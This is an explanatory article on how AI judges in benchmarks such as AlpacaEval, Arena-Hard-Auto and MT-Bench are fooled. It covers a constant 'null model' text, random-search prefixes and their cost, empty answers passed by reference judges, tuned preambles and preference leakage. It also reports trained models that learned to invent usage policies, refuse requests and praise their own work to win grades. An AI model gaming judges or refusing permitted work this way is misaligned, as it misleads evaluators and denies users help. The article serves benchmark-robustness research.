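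Even the simplest version did far better than the adapted earlier attacks, none of which had a raw win rate above 0.2%. It retains a fair amount of the template's structure, since it still makes the submitted answer appear to end early and presents two labelled answers. A partial imitation apparently deceives the judge on some questions but not on most.

The experiment can't show which piece of the framing matters most, since the researchers removed more than one at a time. It also covers only three versions of one text with one judge. The same handwritten text did much worse with GPT-3.5 as the judge, so the size of these differences may be specific to GPT-4 Turbo. Still, the differences are very large, and they fit much better with the judge mistaking the counterfeit comparison for the real one than with any explanation based on persuasion.

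### An openly declared cheat

In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, the paper's lead author, posting as xszheng2020 (2024), told the maintainers what the null model was and asked them to add it to the leaderboard. Yann Dubois, who maintains AlpacaEval and led the work on its length correction, asked whether the text had been trained on the benchmark's questions. He wrote that he would normally reject such a submission, but that this one had some value in making people aware of potential problems.

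The researchers replied that they had used none of AlpacaEval's questions, and suggested adding a mark to set the entry apart. Dubois accepted the entry on 23 October 2024, provided that its name included the word "adversarial" and that the fixed text was in the project's files where people could find it. Zheng and colleagues presented the work in a talk at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

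Klu reports that the null model is still the highest entry, at 86.46%, on a leaderboard whose results date from 27 December 2024. Klu leaves it out of its own table of top models because it was a demonstration rather than a usable model.

None of this is evidence that any other model on the leaderboard cheated in the same way. The paper calls its experiments "primarily proof-of-concept" and accuses nobody. In the discussion with Dubois, Tianyu Pang, one of the researchers, said the null model might be more legitimate than some trained models with data contamination, meaning that their training data included test questions. But he named no model, and contamination is a different problem from faking a comparison.

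A crude null model would also be easy to catch. The instructions on PyPI require contributors to submit their model's answers and the judge's verdicts with the score, so anyone who opened the files would find the same text 805 times. A disguised version would be harder to find. Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could use language models to write less conspicuous texts. They also attached their own text to GPT-3.5's ordinary answers and tuned it by random search with Llama models as judges, pushing the win rate above 90%. Such a submission would contain a different, relevant answer to each question, but anyone who read to the end would still see the added text.

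A surprisingly high score is also not enough to justify suspicion. A system based on a nine-billion-parameter model is 21 points ahead of GPT-4o, but there could be a legitimate reason. Preference optimisation, for instance, can teach a model to write the kind of answer that judges like. The null model's score is also weak evidence of how well GPT-4 Turbo compares two real answers. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena comes from models built to answer the questions, and it could hold for them while offering no protection against a submission that isn't.

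## Which benchmarks and judges the exploit works on

The null model's best AlpacaEval score came from random search. A cheater can use the same procedure to adapt the null model to another benchmark or judge.

### How random search works

Zheng and colleagues put a prefix of tokens in front of the handwritten text. At each step, a program replaces the token at a random position in the prefix with a random token, then has the judge compare the altered text with the baseline model's answers to a few training questions. The program keeps the change if the text does at least as well as the best version so far, and otherwise restores the old token.

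Progress is measured by a loss, a number that falls as the text improves:

$$L(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log p_j(s).$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $N$ is the number of training questions, and $p_j(s)$ is the judge's probability of choosing the null model on question $j$.

The judge's probabilities let the search detect improvements even when the text loses every comparison. Raising the judge's preference for the text from 1% to 2% doesn't change any verdicts, but it lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

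The logarithm also makes a single bad failure add a lot to the loss. Suppose one prefix gives the null model a 90% chance on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth, while another gives it 60% on all ten. The first has the higher average, 81%, but its loss is 7.9, compared with 5.1 for the second. The search therefore tends towards a prefix that works on every training question, which is necessary because the text will be used on unseen questions.

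For AlpacaEval, the researchers used 10 training questions and 384 steps. That makes 3,840 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge compares each pair in both orders. At the per-comparison price of an ordinary AlpacaEval run, the queries would cost less than $100.

### Why the result carries over to unseen questions

The ten training questions came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, and not from AlpacaEval. Most of the judge's input stays the same from one question to the next, since the judge template and the null model's text are fixed. The structured response is designed to make the judge disregard or misread the parts that vary, which are the question and the baseline's answer. A prefix that strengthens this effect on ten questions therefore has a good chance of doing so on AlpacaEval's 805.

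Zheng and colleagues measured how much a cheater loses by not knowing the test questions. With two open models from Meta as judges, they ran the search once on public questions and once on AlpacaEval's own. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge, the LC win rate was 95.4% without the test questions and 99.8% with them. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the rates were 95.1% and 99.4%. The raw win rates differed more, by 13.1 and 6.6 points, but were above 86% even without the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would therefore do little to prevent this exploit.

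### Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench

Each benchmark has its own template, so the researchers wrote a separate structured response for each and then ran a separate search. The method therefore carries over between benchmarks, but the specific text does not. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge throughout.

| Benchmark | Training questions | Search steps | Handwritten text | After search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
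| AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC win rate) | 10 | 384 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 8 | 96 | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench (grade out of 10) | 4 | 64 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

After the search, the null model was level with the best verified model on Arena-Hard-Auto, since the 0.4-point difference is well within the confidence intervals. This benchmark should be harder to exploit because its judge must write its own solution before comparing the answers, which should make an irrelevant text stand out, and is given each pair in both orders. The cheating text includes material meant to make the judge skip its own solution. The null model used about 205 tokens per answer, compared with the other model's 662, and no length correction raised its score.

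MT-Bench does not show the judge a rival answer that it could confuse with the null model's, so the text presents a fake question that calls for no output. GPT-4 Turbo gave the null model an average grade of 9.55, which means nearly full marks almost everywhere. The lead over the best model is less certain than it looks, because the null model's score covers only the first turn of each conversation, while the standard MT-Bench score averages both turns.

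### The same text with other judges

The handwritten text barely worked on other judges. Zheng and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval with four open models as judges, and included GPT-3.5's real answers for comparison. All figures are LC win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| Judge | GPT-3.5's real answers | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 2.9 | 95.4 |
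| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.5 | 0.4 | 95.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.8 | 0.7 | 99.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 43.9 | 0.1 | 95.3 |

Some of these models are poor judges anyway. Mistral-7B, for example, rates GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 Turbo after controlling for length. But Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, almost as often as AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge, and the handwritten text rarely worked on it.

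Random search then raised the null model's score above 95% with all of these judges. For the Llama models, the search ran for 8,192 steps, about 21 times as many as for GPT-4 Turbo, which is practical when the judge runs on the cheater's own hardware. Since the handwritten text alone scored near zero, the prefix must account for nearly all of the gain. Nobody has shown that the prefix works by causing the same misreading that fools GPT-4 Turbo.

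The researchers also tested the two texts they had prepared for GPT-4 Turbo, unchanged, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The handwritten text got an LC win rate of 13.5%, and the version with the searched prefix got 0.4%. The prefix had added almost 10 points with GPT-4 Turbo, but with GPT-3.5 it eliminated most of the text's win rate. The prefix therefore works across questions but is specific to one judge.

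Other attacks have transferred better. Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used one model to find short phrases that also inflated scores from other judges. But they added the phrases to the end of real answers, and the phrases worked much better on judges that give absolute grades than on judges that compare two answers.

### Are judges that follow instructions well easier to fool?

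Zheng and colleagues suggest that the handwritten text fails on the Llama models because those models follow instructions less well than GPT-4 Turbo. If so, models that follow instructions better would be more vulnerable as judges. To support this, they plot the loss of the structured response against each judge's own LC win rate on AlpacaEval, their measure of instruction-following. The loss falls as the win rate rises.

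This evidence is thin because the paper gives win rates for the handwritten text with only six judges, and GPT-4 Turbo, at 76.8%, is far ahead of the other five. Those five show no clear trend. Llama-3-70B is more capable than Llama-3-8B but gave the text a lower win rate, and GPT-3.5, an older model, gave it a win rate more than four times as high as any of the open models did. The measure of ability is also questionable, since an AlpacaEval score reflects how strongly GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers, which is not the same as how carefully the model follows instructions.

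Another likely reason for GPT-4 Turbo's high figure is that the researchers designed the text around that judge's habits, including its tendency to favor the first answer. Llama-3-70B tends to favor the last one, which counts against the null model in both positions. When the null model comes second, the last empty answer carries the baseline's label, and when it comes first, the last answer in the prompt is the baseline's real one. Even when the null model came first, the text did better with Llama-3-70B than the persuasive texts had, which suggests that the structure has some effect on this judge. The paper does not report the obvious test of reversing the order of the counterfeit pair.

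Instruction-following can't be the whole explanation either, since GPT-4 Turbo ignored direct instructions to choose a particular label. If it matters, it is probably because a capable model recognises a well-formed task in the middle of a long prompt and starts working on it.

Studies of other attacks do not find that stronger judges are generally easier to fool. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports success rates 25 to 30 points lower for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus than for open models. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested fake completion, an attack similar to the structured response, which makes the judge's task look already finished. They attached it to poor translations and asked four open models of similar size to choose between these and good ones. With Arena-Hard-Auto's template, Mistral-7B failed to choose the good translation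 96% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 39%, OpenChat-3.5 3% and Llama-3.1-8B never. With a template from Google, Llama-3.1-8B failed 73% of the time. A judge's general ability can hardly explain these differences, because they depend so much on how a particular model responds to a particular template.

### Empty answers marked as correct

Judges that check answers against a reference can also accept constant texts with no counterfeit structure. Such a judge is given a question, a response and the correct answer, and outputs whether the response matches the answer. Developers use these judges mainly to reward models during training on problems with known answers. Unlike AlpacaEval's judge, they don't have to compare two responses or decide what a human would like, so they should easily reject an empty response.

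Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems, and 94% of its responses were the same two-word heading announcing its reasoning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, still marked about 90% of its responses as correct.

They then tested ten content-free responses on five sets of questions, four on mathematics or general reasoning and one on mixed subjects. The responses included a blank space, a colon, the word for "solution" in several languages, and a sentence promising to work through the problem. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepts such a response.

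| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The averages combine very different results across question sets. GPT-4o accepted the promise to work through the problem on 53.6% of grade-school mathematics questions, but on only 15.3% of questions from a mathematics competition. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics set and on none of the mixed-subject questions. Some models trained specifically to check answers did better on average, and the researchers retrained others to reject almost all such responses.

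One possible cause is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own result matches the reference, and outputs "yes" without properly checking the response. Zhao and colleagues observed that Claude 4 sometimes did this. When they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On a general reasoning set it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the only cause.

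Larger models did not do consistently better or worse either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the smallest model, which was almost useless as a judge. It then rose, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again for the largest models. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

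These rates don't indicate likely AlpacaEval win rates, because AlpacaEval's judge would compare the colon with a full answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the colon is plainly the worse response.

The weakness persists in newer open models. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) generated short, ordinary-looking responses from words to which the judge model assigned a high probability of coming next. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of questions had at least one such response that fooled the judge. This measure favors the attacker, who may try hundreds of responses per question, and the median response worked on 30.3% of questions. But a single casual word of agreement fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. The same responses worked much less often when they followed a wrong solution instead of replacing it, succeeding at most 23% of the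 time on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Zheng and colleagues' results still apply directly to anyone who runs AlpacaEval with its original judge, as the 2026 paper on UIDPO did. It is less clear whether they apply to newer judges, because searches found no published test of the null model's fixed text on a judge released in 2025 or 2026.

The closest substitute is the study by Li, Xu and colleagues, which covers 15 attacks, including an adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method and one that submits an empty answer. Averaged over seven attacks, GPT-5 gave the tampered answer a higher grade 82.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120B and 71.3% for the older GPT-4o. These figures count any rise in the grade, however small, after allowing for changes in the answer's quality. GPT-5's average rise was about 1.2 points out of 10.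 The newer models can still be manipulated, but the seven attacks tampered with real, if poor, answers, so their average does not show whether a constant text could beat a good answer.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a newer judge can prefer a non-answer in a pairwise benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high grades from a small judge that reasons before grading. Nobody told the model to cheat, but it learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy. It invented a policy to fit the request, then added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, this strategy gave it a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and a higher rank than Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

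This model writes a different refusal for each request, so it is not a null model, but like a null model it provides nothing the user asked for. Its trick carried over to GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, whereas the searched prefix was almost useless against GPT-3.5. A false claim about policy may transfer more easily because it is written in ordinary language and gives a judge a seemingly good reason to approve of an unhelpful answer, while a string of random tokens depends on the quirks of one model.

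Routine checks of judges can miss this kind of failure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND and applies it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The tool changes an answer's layout, wording or length to see whether the verdict stays the same, and rewrites good answers into bad ones to see whether the verdict changes. None of the tests the paper describes submits an empty answer or the same text for every question.

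## Relevant answers tuned to please the judge

Anyone who reads a null model's submission can see that it doesn't answer the prompts. A cheater who expects people to read the submission needs real answers and a less visible way to raise their score.

In the simplest version, Zheng and colleagues attached their cheating text to GPT-3.5's ordinary answers. With the two Llama-3 models as judges, these relevant answers gave the random search a much better start than the null model did. Both kinds of submission ended above 90%, however, so the attached text was probably responsible for most of the result. In 2024, Raina and colleagues also tested universal phrases added to the end of real answers.

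In both cases, any reader can find the added words. A cheater can avoid this by changing how the model writes the answer itself.

### Preambles trained on the judge's grades

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) changed the extra instructions that a model reads before the question, called the preamble or system prompt, instead of editing its finished answers. A small model, the preamble generator, writes a new preamble for each question. The answering model's parameters stay fixed, and the judge receives only the question and the answer.

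To train the generator, the researchers had it write two preambles, $p$ and $p'$, for a question $q$. The answering model then produced one answer under each, $c$ and $c'$. The judge, Cohere's Command R+, graded both out of 10 using MT-Bench's prompts, and training made the generator more likely to write the preamble that had earned the higher grade. In simplified notation, the loss is

$$L=\Big(R(q,c)-R(q,c')-\beta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_0(p)}-\ln\frac{\pi(p')}{\pi_0(p')}\Big]\Big)^2 .$$

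$R$ is the judge's grade, $\pi(p)$ is the generator's current probability of writing a preamble, and $\pi_0(p)$ is its probability before training. The loss reaches zero when the generator has shifted towards the better preamble in proportion to the difference in grades. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger shift. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.03, which let the generator drift far from normal writing if doing so earned higher grades.

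The training questions came from UltraFeedback, not from MT-Bench. Training one generator took at most 128,000 queries to the judge and cost about $500. The researchers compared the result with five earlier attacks that edit a finished answer, such as by adding an invented citation or a claim that most people gave it top marks.

| Answering model | No attack | Best earlier attack | Tuned preambles |
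|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R (35B) | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

These are MT-Bench grades from Command R+. The gain is substantial for the smallest model and slight for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.59).

Command R7B's average grade for mathematics rose from 3.43 to 6.51, which accounts for 60% of its overall improvement. Coding and reasoning account for nearly all the rest, while its grades for writing and the humanities hardly changed.

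Mathematics answers can also be checked for correctness, and the preambles apparently didn't improve them. Across the three models, 45.9% of the mathematics and reasoning answers were correct without the preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge still gave higher grades to the answers written with preambles, even though it had reference answers for these questions. Alazraki and colleagues noticed that these answers set out their working in separate paragraphs with explanatory headings, and they suggest that this layout alone may have raised the grades. The accuracy figures pool all three models, however, so they don't rule out some real improvement in Command R7B.

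The Command generators' preambles read like sensible exam advice, such as planning a structure, showing each step and checking the result. The Llama generator's preambles repeat the same phrases and make little sense to a human reader, yet they also raised grades. When the researchers hid the question from the generator, so that it could give only general advice, Command R7B still reached 7.76. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore came from a way of answering that the judge graded higher whatever the question.

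### Other judges, other benchmarks and human readers

The preambles also worked to some extent on other judges, as a general way of answering should. Without retraining, they raised Command R7B's MT-Bench grade by 0.49 points with GPT-3.5 as judge, 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 with Claude Haiku. Four of the five earlier attacks lowered the grade with all three judges. A preference for well-organised answers is much more common among judges than the quirks that the null model's searched prefix relied on.

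Preambles transferred less consistently between answering models. Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well with preambles trained for a Command model as with its own, but Command R7B scored only 7.40 with preambles trained for Llama.

The evidence from Arena-Hard-Auto is weaker. With Command R+ as judge, Command R7B's score rose from 58.3 to 61.8. With GPT-4, which wasn't used in training, it rose from 27.6 to 28.8, a difference within the variation between runs. The preambles may help less on harder questions, or when the judge compares two answers instead of grading one. Since the GPT-4 test changed both the judge and the benchmark, we can't tell which change mattered more.

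Sixteen machine-learning experts could not tell the preamble-driven answers from untouched ones, even though they knew which attacks to look for. They labelled 14% of the preamble-driven answers as tampered with, compared with 12% of the untouched ones, a difference of about one answer given roughly 57 of each kind. But they caught at least 95% of the answers with inserted phrases, citations or signs of a staged revision. An automatic filter for improbable text missed 90% of the preamble-driven answers. These answers are hard to detect because the model wrote them in its normal way and the instructions that shaped them never appear in the submission.

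### Ordinary training against a judge

Developers can get a similar result without meaning to deceive anyone. Preference optimisation often uses another model to judge which of two answers is better. If that model overrates long or neatly formatted answers, training makes the developers' model more likely to produce them.

Adding length control to AlpacaEval gave some evidence of this. Dubois and colleagues report that open models that had gone through preference training fell furthest in rank. Besides Snorkel's model, a similar one tuned with a method called KTO and a tuned version of Yi-34B also lost eight places each. Claude 3 Opus, which gave much shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

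This pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, but it doesn't show whether that was intentional, and it has exceptions. Guanaco-13B, an older model trained only to imitate example answers, fell 12 places although its score changed by half a point. Scores near the bottom of the leaderboard are so close together that a tiny change can move a model down many places.

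*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compares several preference-optimisation methods on a range of measures. On each measure, at least one method beat the baseline, but the improvement was very small on everything except the judge's score. This pattern could come from over-optimisation to the judge, or from real improvements in conversation that the other tests weren't designed to measure.

Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate the grades of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained other models to earn high grades from the small judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the responses too. When the small judges graded without reasoning first, most models eventually earned the top grade of 9 from them, while the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Making the small judge larger delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

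When the judges reasoned before grading, both sets of grades kept rising, but in this experiment a model learned to invent policies and refuse requests. Another version, whose judge compared answers in pairs, produced an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 86.2% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, even with style control. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%, and GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, scored 60.6% itself.

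This model answered the question, but it also restated the request with extra requirements that its answer met, and it praised its own work. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's and mark the rival answer down for missing them.

### Learning from the judge's own answers

A judge can also favour a model that imitates it. AlpacaEval's leaderboard page warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs, and its documentation on PyPI gives a similar warning.

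*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of a smaller model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. For each pair of students, a student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the pair's two teachers. If a student wins 59% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 41% with the other teacher, its average is 50% and its score is 18%. The researchers average the two students' scores.

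On AlpacaEval 2.0, the score was between 18% and 20% for every pair that included Gemini, but only about 2% for GPT-4o and Llama. The measure detects only favouritism that the other judge doesn't share, so GPT-4o and Llama may just favour similar styles. Style seems to account for a good part of the effect, since the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their content. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so the favouritism probably didn't depend on recognising them.

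The student scored 18.4% on AlpacaEval when it imitated the teacher's answers, but 2.7% when it was trained with direct preference optimisation, where the teacher only chose between two existing answers. The lower score is somewhat reassuring for the many preference-optimisation studies that report AlpacaEval results, although a small bias can still matter when methods differ by a point or less.

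Larger differences between models seem to persist when the judge changes. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same order each time. Mistral Large even rated two other models above itself.

### Where optimisation becomes gaming

The technique alone doesn't show whether a developer is gaming a benchmark, because writing a system prompt, training on preferences and learning from a stronger model are all normal ways to improve a model. The developer's intent isn't a reliable test either, since Liu and colleagues' model learned to deceive its judges without anyone asking it to.

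A more useful test is whether human readers also prefer the changed answers, because the judge's score is meant to estimate their preferences. A developer has earned a higher score if readers agree that the answers are better, but if they see no improvement, the extra points come from the judge's errors.

Alazraki and colleagues ran this test on Command R7B. Machine-learning experts graded its answers out of 10 for correctness and quality without knowing which ones came from tuned preambles. Their average score was 6.22 without the preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average rose from 7.29 to 7.93. The experts labelled 118 of 240 answers "good" without the preambles and 113 of 240 with them. A sample of this size could miss a real improvement of a few tenths of a point, but the experts' grades show no sign of one as large as the increase in the judge's scores.

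Shipping a product with its preamble would not make its benchmark score more accurate, because readers found the model no better with the preamble. A developer could argue that the benchmark fairly scored the whole system as shipped. That would answer the complaint about disclosure, which arises because people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking of models without special prompts.

Li, Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with human ones. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, each including one from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 sometimes chose the student's answer when people preferred the other, and sometimes made the opposite error. The first error rate was 17.8 points higher, so GPT-4 favored its students more than human readers did.

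Longer answers are a less clear-cut case. Human annotators also tend to choose them, so a model that learns to write more may deserve part of its higher score. But according to the documentation on PyPI, crowd-workers often favour style over factuality. A developer could exploit that preference as easily as a judge's bias. When a question has a correct answer, checking the response against it is safer than asking which response people like, as the mathematics results show.

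The test can also give different results at different points in the same training run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges, the larger judge's grades rose and then fell, which suggests that early training brought real improvement. A developer who watched only the small judge's grades would have seen no turning point. The larger judge was also a model, though, so human readers might have placed the turning point elsewhere.

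## What the exploits show about regression debiasing

AlpacaEval's length correction raised the null model's scores. The handwritten text went from a raw win rate of 59.5% to an LC win rate of 76.8%, and the version tuned by random search went from 76.9% to 86.5%. The correction didn't create the exploit, since both raw win rates were already far too high for a model that answers nothing. But it moved both scores further from zero, where human readers would presumably put them.

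### Why the model term absorbs the judge's errors

The regression predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the length difference and the question. It has no separate measure of how good an answer is. What Dubois and colleagues call the direct effect of the model is whatever influence on the verdict remains after allowing for length and the question. For an ordinary model, most of that remainder is plausibly quality. But the judge can also make errors that have nothing to do with length, and those errors end up in the same place. If $q$ is the part of the model term that comes from quality and $e$ is the part that comes from such errors, the regression can estimate only their sum:

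$$\theta_m-\theta_b \approx q+e .$$

An LC win rate of 76.8% corresponds to $q + e$ of about 1.2. If human readers preferred the null model's text 1% of the time, $q$ would be about −4.6 and $e$ about 5.8. You couldn't tell this from the fit, because a good model with no judge errors in its favour could produce the same sum.

In the causal terms that Dubois and colleagues use, deceiving the judge is a direct effect. It doesn't pass through length, so blocking that path doesn't remove it. More data wouldn't help either, because ten times as many questions would only give a more precise estimate of the same sum.

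The regression can also carry the error into comparisons that the judge never made. It gives each model a strength and subtracts one from the other, so it can predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, as Dubois and colleagues point out. Ignoring question difficulty, it predicts that the tuned null model would beat GPT-4o about 83% of the time and Falcon-7B-Instruct, an early open model with an LC win rate of 4.0%, more than 99% of the time. These predictions assume that a weaker opponent is easier to beat. That is doubtful here, because the structured response works by making the judge disregard or misread the opponent's answer, and would probably do so about as often whichever model it faced.

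### How much credit the null model received

These gains are better compared in log-odds than in percentage points, because the regression adds its terms before the logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Log-odds are the logarithm of the win rate divided by the loss rate. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 59.5% has about 0.38 and 76.8% has about 1.20, so the correction added about 0.81 to the handwritten text's score.

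The table applies the same arithmetic to other results from Dubois and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.

| Submission | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Gain in log-odds (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 15.8 | 30.2 | 0.84 |
| Claude 2 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 0.64 |
| Null model, handwritten text | 59.5 | 76.8 | 0.81 |
| Null model, after random search | 76.9 | 86.5 | 0.65 |
| Best community entry | 77.6 | 78.5 | 0.05 |

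The null model received about as much credit as two honest models that write concisely, whose answers averaged a little more than half the length of the baseline's. If the judge undervalues short answers, it is fair to raise those two models' scores somewhat. The null model's text is also short, but the judge had not undervalued it.

As with truncated answers, the regression has no input that could separate the null model from an honest one. An honest model with the same verdicts and lengths on all 805 questions would get the same LC win rate.

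This arithmetic is only approximate, because an LC win rate averages predictions over questions, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. For example, if a model's chances are 10% on one question and 90% on another, adding 1 to the log-odds of each raises the average from 50% to about 60%, a gain of only 0.39 in the log-odds of the average. A fake that fools the judge completely on some questions and not at all on others could therefore have received more credit than the table suggests. The close match between 0.81 and 0.84 is partly a coincidence, but it is safe to say that the credits are similar in size.

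The credit changed the null model's standing on the leaderboard. The handwritten text trailed the best community entry by 18 points in raw win rate but by less than 2 points in LC win rate. The correction added almost nothing to the community entry's score.

The less convincing fakes gained even more. The version that imitated the template least gained about 1.19 in log-odds, and the intermediate version gained about 1.04. The weakness that truncation exploits is a more likely explanation than their shorter length, since they are at most about 200 characters shorter than the full version, a small difference compared with the baseline's average length. Because each submission gets its own length coefficient, the regression may attribute a weak fake's losses to length if those losses fall mostly on questions where the baseline's answers are long.

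### Extrapolating to equal length

Zheng and colleagues say that the LC win rates are generally higher "because of their short length", and they conclude that AlpacaEval 2.0 is not robust to cheating by length either. They don't state how long their AlpacaEval text is, but the handwritten version they print is a few hundred characters long, so it must be much shorter than most of the baseline's answers, though some of those may be just as short.

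A null model's output always has the same length, so the length difference changes only when the length of the baseline's answer does. That depends largely on the question, since a request for a date needs fewer words than a request for an essay. For a null model, then, the length coefficient mainly describes how the judge's verdicts differ between questions with short and long baseline answers. Ordinary models mostly avoid this statistical problem because their answers also vary in length, so even a model that is concise on average will usually have some answers about as long as the baseline's.

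The question term should account for some of that variation, but Dubois and colleagues estimate question difficulty from the whole leaderboard, which consists almost entirely of models that try to answer. Their estimate therefore measures how hard it is to beat the baseline with a real answer. There is no reason to expect the questions where that is hard to be the ones where a judge recognizes a fake answer.

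Removing the length term raised the null model's score, so the fitted coefficient was almost certainly positive, meaning the null model tended to do better where the baseline's answer was shorter. Perhaps a short answer is easier for the judge to disregard. Zheng and colleagues do not break down the verdicts by length, so this is a guess.

Whatever the reason, the LC win rate extends that trend to the point where the baseline's answer is as short as the null model's. An invented example shows how much the result can depend on this extrapolation. Suppose the constant text is 400 characters long and the length differences have a standard deviation of 1,000 characters. The table ignores question difficulty and compares the predictions of two possible fits, one with a model term of 0.4 and no length effect, and the other with a model term of 1.2 and a length coefficient of 0.87.

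| Length of the baseline's answer | Value of the tanh function | Prediction with no length effect | Prediction with a length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −0.99 | 60% | 58% |
| 2,000 | −0.92 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | −0.54 | 60% | 68% |
| 400 (equal length) | 0 | 60% | 77% |

The two fits barely differ on questions with long baseline answers, where most of the data would be. Yet their LC win rates are 60% and 77%, about as far apart as the handwritten text's real scores before and after correction. Choosing between the fits therefore depends on the minority of questions with short baseline answers.

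Regularisation should favour the smaller length effect when the evidence is weak. AlpacaEval's weak penalty didn't prevent these gains, however.

It is also unclear what "equal length" would mean for a null model. With an honest model, a developer could ask for more detail to get longer answers and roughly check the prediction. A null model doesn't answer the question, so it has no answer to lengthen. Padding its text to 2,000 characters would create a different text, which might deceive the judge more or less often.

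A benchmark could guard against the extrapolation by withholding the LC win rate when too few answers are close to the baseline's in length. A cheater might then pad the text. If the padded version still fooled the judge as often, its LC win rate would be close to its raw win rate, because the length differences would fall on both sides of zero. The tuned null model's raw win rate of 76.9% is 19 points above the best verified LC win rate, so it would still score higher without any gain from the length adjustment.

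AdapAlpaca, from Hu and colleagues, also avoids the extrapolation by comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, but it wouldn't prevent the judge from misreading the prompt. If short baseline answers are easier for the judge to disregard, the null model might do better under AdapAlpaca than its raw win rate suggests.

### Adding more features

Dubois and colleagues say their approach can handle other biases by adding features to the regression. Chatbot Arena does this for human votes with style control, which adds features for length, headings, bold text and lists. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, defines each feature as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one.

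After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

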